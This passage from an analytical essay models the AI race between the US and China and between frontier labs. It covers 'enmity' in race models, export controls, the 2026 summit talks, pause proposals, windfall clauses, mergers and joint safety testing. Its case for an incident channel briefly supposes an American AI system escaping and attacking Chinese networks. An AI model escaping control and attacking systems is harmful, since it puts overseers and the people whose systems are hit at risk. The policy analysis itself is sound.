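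Altman makes a similar case under the name "democratic AI". According to Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch*, Altman made this case most fully in a 2024 op-ed in the *Washington Post*. He argued that either the United States and its allies will build the technology and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments will use it to cement and expand their power. His argument makes clear that he wants the United States to win, but not what risk he would run for it. It therefore can't reveal e, which depends on how both outcomes compare with disaster.

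Both companies would also profit from policies that held back Chinese competitors. Anthropic wants the American government to stop Chinese labs from training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice that it believes endangers national security and that also loses it customers. I can't be sure how much Anthropic's argument rests on its commercial interest, but Amodei held this view before Chinese models were much of a commercial threat.

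### American policy

Official statements in Washington imply greater enmity (e) than the companies' statements do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a commission that advises Congress on China, which in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. Taken literally, the slogan means the loser gets nothing, so e equals 1 if a disaster is also worth nothing.

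The US government's conduct suggests a lower level of enmity, or at least a less consistent one. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that week that Chinese buyers could still get licences for the H200, Nvidia's second-best AI chip (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A government that thought a Chinese win as bad as a disaster would be reluctant to let China buy any chip that brought it closer to winning.

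The H200 sales may also be meant to keep Chinese labs dependent on American suppliers, which even an official who greatly feared a Chinese win might want. Nvidia argues that every chip it can't sell in China creates a customer for its Chinese competitor Huawei. But Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, so the sales may not be keeping them dependent.

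### What the Chinese government says

The official Chinese accounts of the two leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on November 19 are much milder. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. He also wanted them to address each other's concerns about trade.

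Neither this report nor the longer Chinese one by Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, mentions chips, export controls or America's lead in AI. But the Chinese report contains an indirect answer to American claims of dominance. It describes Trump as saying that both countries are very strong and should together lead the world toward peace and stability. Xi says the two sides should lengthen their list of areas for cooperation, shorten their list of problems and manage the differences they can't yet resolve.

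Summit reports are polite, so one that omits chips doesn't show that Beijing accepts the export controls. Anthropic writes that the people in China who call the controls futile are mainly party officials and state media, who probably hope to influence American policy, while executives at Chinese labs complain that the chip shortage is holding them back. Anthropic wants tighter controls, so it benefits from this interpretation, but the executives' complaints are hard to explain if the controls do nothing.

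Xi's emphasis on human control could be a sign of a lower e. The Communist Party has spent decades preventing rival centres of power in China, so it has an obvious reason to fear an AI that nobody controls. The worse its leaders think that outcome is compared with an American win, the lower their e. But they would have reason to talk about human control whatever their e, because it commits them to nothing and makes China look like the more responsible power.

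China's leaders also have reason to see an American win as a severe defeat. In Anthropic's preferred future, the United States has an overwhelming advantage and uses it as leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. A reader in Beijing might well conclude that an American win would be very bad even if it were perfectly safe. This also matters to American labs, because in the original race model a hostile laggard makes the leader less careful.

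### Whether defeat is as bad as catastrophe

Some models in which racing looks rational, and some in which treaties look stable, assume that a state considers defeat by a rival exactly as bad as destruction. Aarne and Petrie make this assumption in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* but concede that it is "likely not realistic". They write that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs.

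Aarne and Petrie note that correcting the assumption could make it more tempting to break an agreement, even though one would expect a lower e to make restraint easier. In their example, keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning a race is worth 1.5, and a race carries a 10% risk of disaster. If losing is worth 0, then e is 1, and a state keeps the agreement as long as cheating would give it less than a 74% chance of winning. If losing is worth 0.5, then e falls to two thirds, and a state keeps the agreement only if cheating would give it less than a 61% chance.

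This happens because the agreement in their model preserves the balance of power, so nobody loses while it holds, and a more bearable defeat improves only the outcome of racing. In the game between two labs, one lab always won in the end, so a more bearable defeat also made mutual restraint more attractive. The effect shrinks as the danger grows. If a race carried a 30% risk of disaster, the two thresholds would be 95% and 93%.

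Enmity can also fall because winning is worth less, and that does make the agreement more stable. If losing is worth 0.5 and winning only 1.2, a state with a 10% risk of disaster keeps the agreement unless cheating would give it at least an 87% chance of winning. Persuading governments that victory would bring less power than they imagine encourages restraint in both kinds of model, but persuading them that defeat would be tolerable can backfire.

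There are decent reasons to think victory in the AI race would bring less power than governments imagine. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that even superintelligence could get around every countermeasure protecting a rival's nuclear weapons. A country that lost the race but could still destroy its enemy's cities would not have lost everything. Others expect spies to steal any breakthrough before it gives the winner much advantage.

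Anthropic's own evidence gives the second point some support. The company complains that Chinese labs have stayed within several months of American ones by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and copying the behaviour of American models. If these practices are hard to prevent, a lead may be hard to keep. Anthropic also says that calling the competition a race wrongly suggests a finish line. But it expects a lead to build on itself once AI does most of the research, and if that is right, a lead of a year or two could become permanent.

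The belief that a decisive victory is possible is dangerous whether or not it is true. Rendall and colleagues note that states have started wars to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this is less likely with AI, partly because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and partly because both countries have nuclear weapons. Still, a government that saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might take large risks to stop it. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, which the two countries could already go to war over.

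Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least so far. Anthropic replies in effect that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips and is building an army to use them. Both could be true, because much of the Chinese policy that Anthropic describes aims to spread AI through the economy and the state, which doesn't require getting to superintelligence first.

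If China isn't yet racing, even an American government with e = 1, which cares only about its own chance of winning safely, has a reason not to start. Racing openly could provoke a well-funded competitor that had been content to follow, lowering America's chance of winning and raising the risk of disaster.

### What support for export controls implies

Even a small e is enough to justify export controls, so support for them is not a sign of high enmity. The United States loses some chip sales and goodwill by imposing controls, but it does not have to accept a risk of catastrophe, as it might by speeding up its own research. A person with e = 0.1 could support strict controls and still oppose racing.

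Someone with no enmity might also support them out of distrust, or because they want a larger lead to spend on safety. Amodei gave all of these reasons in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. He said he didn't think authoritarian countries would use powerful AI well, which is enmity. He worried that China's systems wouldn't be safe, which is distrust. And he argued that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe.

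The last argument is consistent with the original race model, in which a bigger lead lets the leader be more careful, but it applies equally whichever country is ahead. Someone who wanted a large gap only for safety would be just as happy for China to have the two-year lead, and could bring that about more simply by asking American labs to stop. Hardly anyone who favours export controls proposes this, so most of them must also feel some enmity or distrust.

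Supporters of the controls are acting on distrust if they would drop them once inspectors found Chinese labs to be as careful as American ones. Anthropic almost certainly wouldn't drop them, because its arguments about repression and military power don't depend on how careful the labs are.

The buffer also has a practical weakness, because a lead for the United States isn't a lead for any one American company. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all within a few months of each other, each still has to hurry, and they could use up a two-year national lead competing with each other. Amodei's plan for democratic countries to limit the pace of their own companies is meant to deal with this. Without something like it, the case for export controls as a safety measure is weak.

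Controls may also make the other side more hostile. Under public information, the leader's safety level in the race model is its lead divided by the laggard's enmity. Suppose the American lead is 0.2 and China's enmity is 0.4, so American labs choose a safety level of 0.5. If controls widen the lead to 0.25 and China's enmity stays the same, safety rises to about 0.63. If controls also convince Chinese leaders that the United States means to dominate them, and China's enmity rises to 0.6, safety falls to about 0.42. Controls raise safety only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. As far as I know, nobody has tried to measure their effect on enmity.

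### The talks of autumn 2026

In the 2025 interview, Amodei was pessimistic about negotiating with China. He said rival American companies have to obey the same laws, whereas countries live in something like "Hobbesian international anarchy". As he understood it, Chinese officials had shown little interest when American officials raised AI safety. He thought truly compelling evidence of danger might change this, and said people who wanted a pause should first produce that evidence.

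By September 2026, both governments were more interested in talks. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of Xi's visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. The seventh item includes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

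The White House called the U.S.-China dialogue on AI the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term for AI, but Xinhua's list uses only "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

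An incident channel is useful even to bitter enemies. If an American AI system escaped and attacked Chinese networks, Washington would want Beijing to know that nobody had ordered the attack. A phone line for such incidents doesn't reduce either side's chance of winning, so the two could agree to one at almost any level of enmity.

The two governments gave different accounts of their November talks in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major operation should start without a human involved. He called the agreement a major achievement. Xinhua reported no such agreement, only Xi's broader statement that AI should remain under human control, which also covers civilian systems and could be applied in many different ways.

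*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. Perhaps the leaders agreed on it in conversation and the Chinese side left it out of its account, or Bessent described a friendly remark as a commitment. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, also describes an agreement on AI safety management but doesn't give its terms. An agreement that only one party describes is hard to enforce, because the other can deny making it.

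The leaders also seem to want different things from any agreement. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hold back innovation. Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Countries can agree on one thing and compete on everything else, as he evidently believed. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, with the dispute over AI chips unresolved. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

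### Amodei's ladder

Amodei's plan for pacing AI development ends with an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. According to ABC News, he has several levels of agreement in mind. The easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. The next would be an agreement to test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body. The hardest would be a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

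The order makes sense given what each side would give up. A government loses almost nothing by promising that its AI won't help terrorists make a plague, since a plague would reach its own people. Testing takes some time and might reveal secrets. A speed limit would restrict the pace of AI development, which both governments think could decide the contest.

Yet a state with a very high e can still gain from a speed limit if the limit does not reduce its chance of winning. Suppose two evenly matched states race with a safety level of 0.8, and a speed limit would raise that level to 0.9 while leaving them evenly matched. At e = 0.9, the limit would raise each state's expected payoff from 0.44 to about 0.50. It would also help at e = 1.

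A limit is harder to agree on when it changes each side's chance of winning. Suppose the United States has a 70% chance of winning the race, and the limit would cut this to 60%. At e = 0.9, its payoff would fall from 0.584 to 0.576, so it would refuse. It would accept only if e were below about 0.83. China would refuse a limit that cut its own chance from 30% to 20%. High enmity therefore still allows an agreement, but only one that keeps each side's chance of winning roughly the same.

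Amodei seems to have this in mind when he argues that a country that went "only somewhat fast" instead of "extremely fast" would lose little of its strategic edge and could make AI much safer. He compares this to the missile treaties of the Cold War, which "limited the potential for destruction while preserving each country's deterrent". The first, in 1972, froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side. Nixon and Brezhnev signed it while their countries were backing opposite sides in Vietnam. Each man could dislike the other's system and find its victory unacceptable and still sign, as long as he believed that more missiles would not make him safer.

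AI fits this pattern less well. A superpower with a thousand missiles gains little from a few hundred more, because it can already destroy its enemy. Nobody knows whether AI has a similar point beyond which further gains matter little. If a slightly better model can build a much better one, a small violation of an agreement could bring a large advantage, and each side would have more reason to cheat.

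The other problem is that AI is hard to count. American satellites could photograph Soviet missile silos, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that estimates of what a system can do are often wrong. Governments could instead count chips, which are physical objects that only a few factories can make. Aarne and Petrie suggest overseeing chip production, tracking the chips afterwards and relying on intelligence agencies to look for secret data centres. That could work for computing power, but a state could still gain from a better algorithm that no inspector would notice.

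### Pausing before talking

The AI Futures Project would reverse Amodei's order and start with the hardest step. Lifland writes that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. The United States should resume work only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing to China, while also trying to slow China down.

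Lifland's group still doesn't want China to win. In its fallback plan, it accepts some extra danger to prevent that, so its effective enmity is well above zero. It disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and the United States might have a long enough lead to take that time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any American lead, so it can't be done without China.

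A country that pauses loses part of its lead if the talks fail, so how attractive a pause is depends on its enmity, e. Suppose the United States now has a 70% chance of winning, with a safety level of 0.7 on both sides. If it pauses and the talks fail, its chance drops to 60%. If they succeed, safety rises to 0.95, but the two countries become equally likely to win. Pausing is then worthwhile if the talks have at least a 23% chance of success at e = 0.5, or an 85% chance at e = 0.9.

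The terms of the deal matter nearly as much. If a successful agreement left the American lead intact, a government with e = 0.9 would need only a 26% chance of success to try it. But China would have to sign an agreement that kept it permanently behind, and its e may be just as high. The United States could offer China something in return. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if the leader won't join, the laggard could make concessions until the agreement is worth more to the leader than the race.

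## Arrangements meant to make a rival's win less bad

Rivals who dislike each other can still agree on what the loser gets. If a developer expects to share in the benefits of a rival's win, or to have a say in how the rival uses its AI, losing is less bad for it and its effective enmity falls. Researchers and companies have proposed several arrangements of this kind. Some already exist, mostly because one of the parties needed money.

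### The Windfall Clause

Under a Windfall Clause, a company promises in advance to give away much of any enormous profits from AI. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed a scale that works like an income tax. A company would owe nothing on profits below 0.1% of the world's economic output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above 10%. The proposal's main aim was to cushion job losses and inequality.

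Bova and colleagues add to the 2013 race model a promise that the winner will give away a share τ of the prize. Donation enmity, d, measures how bad a firm finds it for the prize to go to the chosen causes. At d = 0, the firm finds giving the money away as good as keeping it, and at d = 1, as bad as a disaster.

Take a firm with e = 0.8 under a clause with τ = 0.5 and d = 0.2. If it wins safely, it keeps half the prize, worth 0.5, and gives away the other half, which is worth 0.4 to it, for a payoff of 0.9. If its rival wins safely, the half that the rival keeps is worth 0.1 to the firm and the half that the rival gives away is worth 0.4, for a payoff of 0.5. Losing therefore costs the firm 0.4 out of 0.9, an effective enmity of about 0.44. In general,

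effective enmity = e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

If d = 1, effective enmity stays at e however much the winner gives away, so the choice of causes matters. Bova and colleagues give every firm the same d, but a winner that could send the money to its own foundation would value the donations much more than its rivals would. If d is 0.1 for the winner and 0.7 for the loser, the same 50% pledge lowers effective enmity only from 0.8 to 0.74.

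The income-tax scale would reduce enmity just as little. In an example by O'Keefe and colleagues, a company with $5 trillion in annual profits in 2060 would owe $488 billion, a τ of about 10%. At d = 0.2, that also lowers effective enmity from 0.8 to 0.74. A clause meant to calm a race would have to be far more generous than one meant to help displaced workers.

### When firms gain by joining

Bova and colleagues suggest a clause that binds no firm until every competitor has signed, so no firm has to give money away while its rivals keep theirs. Each firm then only has to decide whether it would be better off if every firm signed or if there were no clause. The table applies their formulas to two firms with e = 0.8 and d = 0.2. The firms sign before they know who is ahead, then race with public capabilities and μ = 1.

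| Share of the prize pledged | Effective enmity | Risk of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 59% | 0.25 |
| Half | 0.44 | 38% | 0.43 |
| All | 0 | 0% | 0.80 |

Each firm does best by pledging the whole prize to good causes, because the race would otherwise destroy so much. Neither firm then minds who wins, so both take full precautions and each gets 1 − d for certain. Firms therefore gain from a full pledge whenever 1 − d exceeds what they could expect from racing. The next table gives the highest d at which they would still sign.

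| Enmity, e | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Firms are more willing to sign a sharing agreement when the race is more dangerous. Bitter rivals give up more by sharing, but they also expect much less from a race. Two firms with e = 0.5 would sign at d = 0.56, even though they would rather a rival kept the money than have it go to those causes. Bova and colleagues warn policymakers against making a race more dangerous to get firms to sign, because the talks might fail.

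All this assumes that the firms know the race is dangerous. A firm with e = 0.8 that wrongly thought the race was perfectly safe would expect a payoff of 0.6 from racing, and would refuse a full pledge at any d above 0.4.

Signing was also cheaper when the idea was new. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that for a company with a 1% chance of making those $5 trillion profits, the promise would cost about $650 million in today's terms, only 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They thought this figure would help directors justify the clause to shareholders. At a 20% chance, the cost would be about $13 billion. A leading lab's shareholders might well object to that now, when Anthropic alone is worth around $1.5 trillion.

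### Whether the leader would withdraw

Once firms know their capabilities, the leader may regret signing, because if it is far enough ahead to be safe anyway, the clause costs it money for no benefit. Bova and colleagues conclude, however, that firms would rarely want to withdraw, and that a clause is often easier to agree on once everyone knows who is ahead.

How often the leader would want to withdraw depends on e. With a full pledge and d = 0.2, the leader's payoff is 0.8, so it wants to leave only if its safety level without the clause, which is its lead divided by e, would be above 0.8. With two firms and μ = 1, this requires a lead of more than 0.64 at e = 0.8, which happens in 13% of races. At e = 0.3, it requires a lead of more than 0.24, which happens in 58% of races. Withdrawals could therefore be common when e is low, but they would do limited damage, because a leader that left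 would be more than 80% safe without any clause.

Some leaders would rather renegotiate the original pledge of 100% of the prize. At e = 0.8, a leader that is 0.2 ahead would have a safety level of only 0.25 without the clause, and it would need to pledge only 79% of the prize to be fully safe. The runner-up would prefer the original 100%, but the smaller pledge would be just as safe.

### A winner that can break its promise

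The clause makes firms careful because they expect the winner to pay. But the payment is due after the race, when the winner has nothing left to gain by paying.

In a 2020 critique, later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike wrote that it could be rational for a company making $11 trillion a year to spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for that year alone. The people drafting the clause beforehand might have $10 million, a millionth as much. He looked for lawsuits with such lopsided spending and found nothing close. McDonald's seems to have outspent the two British activists it sued for libel in 1990 by less than a thousand to one. A reader replied that beyond some point extra lawyers stop helping. That is probably true in a courtroom, but a company with trillions could also lobby to change the law.

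*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an analysis by a law student, argues that under English law, breaking a promise to share windfall profits would usually be cheaper than keeping it. If a company broke the promise before any windfall arrived, a judge might dismiss the windfall as "remote speculation" and award almost nothing. The company could also sell its nearly finished technology to a buyer who hadn't signed, and courts wouldn't undo the sale if the buyer had acted in good faith. The student suggests letting a panel of experts set the damages, and promising a special class of shares instead of money, because courts are more willing to make a company hand over something unique.

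The clause is weaker if firms doubt that the winner will pay, even before anyone breaks it. If firms with e = 0.8 thought the winner had an even chance of honouring the 50% pledge, their effective enmity would be 0.63 instead of 0.44.

OpenAI's history gives some reason to doubt such promises. In 2019 it capped what its investors and employees could earn and left everything above the cap to its nonprofit parent, which is close to a windfall clause. When it restructured as a for-profit business in 2025, it dropped the cap and gave the nonprofit an ordinary stake. OpenAI was still far from a windfall, so a company can evidently get out of such a promise without being all-powerful.

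### What a winner can't give away

Bova and colleagues assume that the winner can give away any part of the prize. That's reasonable for profits, but the winner can't give away the credit for coming first, and sharing the profits won't reassure a loser who fears the winner's values. If only 30% of the prize is money, the largest possible τ is 0.3. At e = 0.8 and d = 0.2, giving away all of the money would then lower effective enmity only to 0.6.

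Distrust also survives, because giving away the prize doesn't make the winner's AI any safer.

### Merging projects

In a merger, the people who would have lost become partners in the winning project, so they share the money and the credit and help decide how to use the AI. They can also see the project's precautions for themselves, so a merger lowers distrust as well as the prize. It may also lower dislike, if colleagues come to feel that they are on the same side.

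But the effect on safety depends on which labs merge. Suppose three labs with e = 0.5 have capabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. The leader is only 0.1 ahead, so its safety level is 0.2. If it merges with the runner-up, the new lab is at least 0.5 ahead of the third and can take full precautions. If the two weaker labs merge instead and draw level with the leader, safety falls to zero.

No two leading labs have merged, and Amodei declined the merger that OpenAI's board proposed in 2023. The idea came back in October 2026 as the "Demis plan", one of three AI endgames that Altman described to his staff. Under that plan, as The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) describes it, the labs might instead stay separate but do their research through one international consortium that supplied frontier models to the participating countries.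 According to 龙, Altman said OpenAI would have to decide within a year which plan to support, and that he didn't want power in the industry to become too concentrated.

That worry is the most serious objection to a merger. A single project would have no competitor to expose its mistakes or hire its disillusioned staff, and whoever controlled it would control the technology. The worse the race would be, the less this objection should count. In the two-firm race above, each firm with e = 0.8 expects a payoff of 0.25, so it should prefer a perfectly safe merged project unless it thinks the concentration of power would destroy more than three quarters of the value of winning. With e = 0.1, each firm expects 0.86, so it should refuse if it thinks the loss would exceed 14%.

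Friendly rivals have the least reason to merge, and bitter rivals would struggle to agree on who should run the merged lab. OpenAI's founders fell out in 2017 over who would control it, when it was still a small lab. The Chinese government might also see a merger of American labs as the start of a national project and become more determined to catch up.

### Shares in a rival

A company that owns part of a rival gains something when the rival wins. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Both sell models that compete with Anthropic's. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI and also bought Anthropic shares, and Amazon has committed to investing up to $50 billion in OpenAI (Quartz 2026).

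Suppose Google cares only about profit, and the prize is the same size whoever wins. Without its Anthropic shares, its enmity (e) toward Anthropic would be 1. The shares give it 13.4% of the prize if Anthropic wins, so its effective enmity is about 0.87. Google also gains as a supplier, since Anthropic has committed to spending at least $121 billion on Google's services by 2033.

Google's stake in Anthropic lowers Google's enmity but not Anthropic's. Since it is the runner-up's enmity that makes a leader less careful, the stake should make the race safer if Google is chasing Anthropic, but not if Anthropic is chasing Google.

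But the investment also gave Anthropic the money to race. Amazon and Google have together put in about $51 billion. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. That gives Anthropic a reason to hurry. Because the shares carry no votes, neither investor can make Anthropic slow down or be more careful.

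Antitrust law limits how far this could go. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these investments when she led the US Federal Trade Commission, says they create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators worried about. An AI race would be safer if rivals no longer minded losing, but competition law tries to prevent that indifference. A clause requiring the winner to pay the losers instead of charities would raise the same problem.

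Companies can also give shares to the public. The News International reported that Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund before its listing. At d = 0.2, that would lower a rival's effective enmity toward Anthropic only from 0.8 to 0.77. But once a fund holds the shares, it doesn't have to sue to get the money.

### Joint safety work and outside evaluators

Rivals that work together on safety learn how careful the other is, and both may become safer, but the winner still takes the whole prize. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several kinds of joint work, including testing each other's models, sharing incident reports, pooling computing power and agreeing to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. Felstead also argues that collaboration can reduce hostility, citing Armstrong and colleagues, who suggested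 this but didn't test it. It's plausible, since Chen and Li's volunteers envied members of their own group much less than outsiders, but labs might also quarrel over the work.

Six large AI companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that set up an information-sharing agreement in 2025, though few details are public. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer. They later came close to a formal agreement to do so again, as The Information first reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, but dropped it while drawing up contracts. The reasons remain unknown.

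Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, suggests some possible reasons the deal failed. A lab that lets a rival probe its model shows the rival where the model fails, and the rival could use the model's answers to train a cheaper copy. There is also a legal risk. If a lab released a model after a rival had warned of a danger, Musk said, "the liability in that case would be enormous." A lab could avoid that risk by never asking for the test. These reasons would apply even to labs with no enmity, so the deal's failure is weak evidence about e. Ehsan thinks only a rule binding every lab would solve the problem, but adds that two dominant labs certifying each other could shut out newcomers without making anyone much safer.

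In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). The companies' plan for a joint standards body followed that autumn. But informal sharing has limits. According to 龙, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called improperly sharing information with outside organisations.

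Antitrust law can hinder joint testing as well as a joint pause, because test results can contain commercial secrets. Felstead adds that labs may hold back even if no regulator would object, and proposes legal protection modelled on existing American rules for joint research. A windfall clause that pays charities doesn't restrict anyone's output, so it would probably be easier to defend than a pause.

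Outside evaluators, whom several labs now host or have agreed to host, can also reduce distrust but not enmity. They can tell a developer that its rival's AI is less likely to cause a disaster than it feared, but their reports don't change who gets the money and power if the rival wins. A favorable report would therefore do little to reassure a lab whose e is already high, and an unfavorable one would increase any lab's distrust.

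In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's stock-market filing that it will accept embedded evaluators on its own but slow down only if the whole industry does. Accepting evaluators barely reduces a lab's chance of winning, whereas slowing down alone could reduce it a good deal.

### Sharing between states

O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a windfall clause could pay out across borders, which most taxes don't, and hope this would make countries less hostile over AI. Bova and colleagues leave windfall clauses between governments to later research.

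Rivals would have to promise each other very large benefits to make a pause between them stable. Suppose two states each have e = 0.9, and each promises the other benefits worth 0.15 if it wins. The winner's payoff falls from 1 to 0.85 and the loser's rises from 0.1 to 0.25, which lowers effective enmity to about 0.71. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a pause between two evenly matched states is stable only when e is below about 0.39. To reach that level, each state would have to promise the other nearly a third of the value of winning. Money may not be enough anyway, because governments mostly fear the other side's military power.

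States also have no court that could make the winner pay. A consortium like the one in the "Demis plan" might partly solve this by giving its members each model as it is built, so no member has to rely on the winner's generosity later. But if the consortium broke up, the weaker members would have the means to race because they had the models, and they would be closer to the leader than before.

An international inspectorate of the kind Altman prefers would be easier to agree on, because each country would keep its own AI. It would mainly reduce distrust, as would the dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China set up in September 2026. Those two arrangements don't involve sharing the benefits of AI or control over it.
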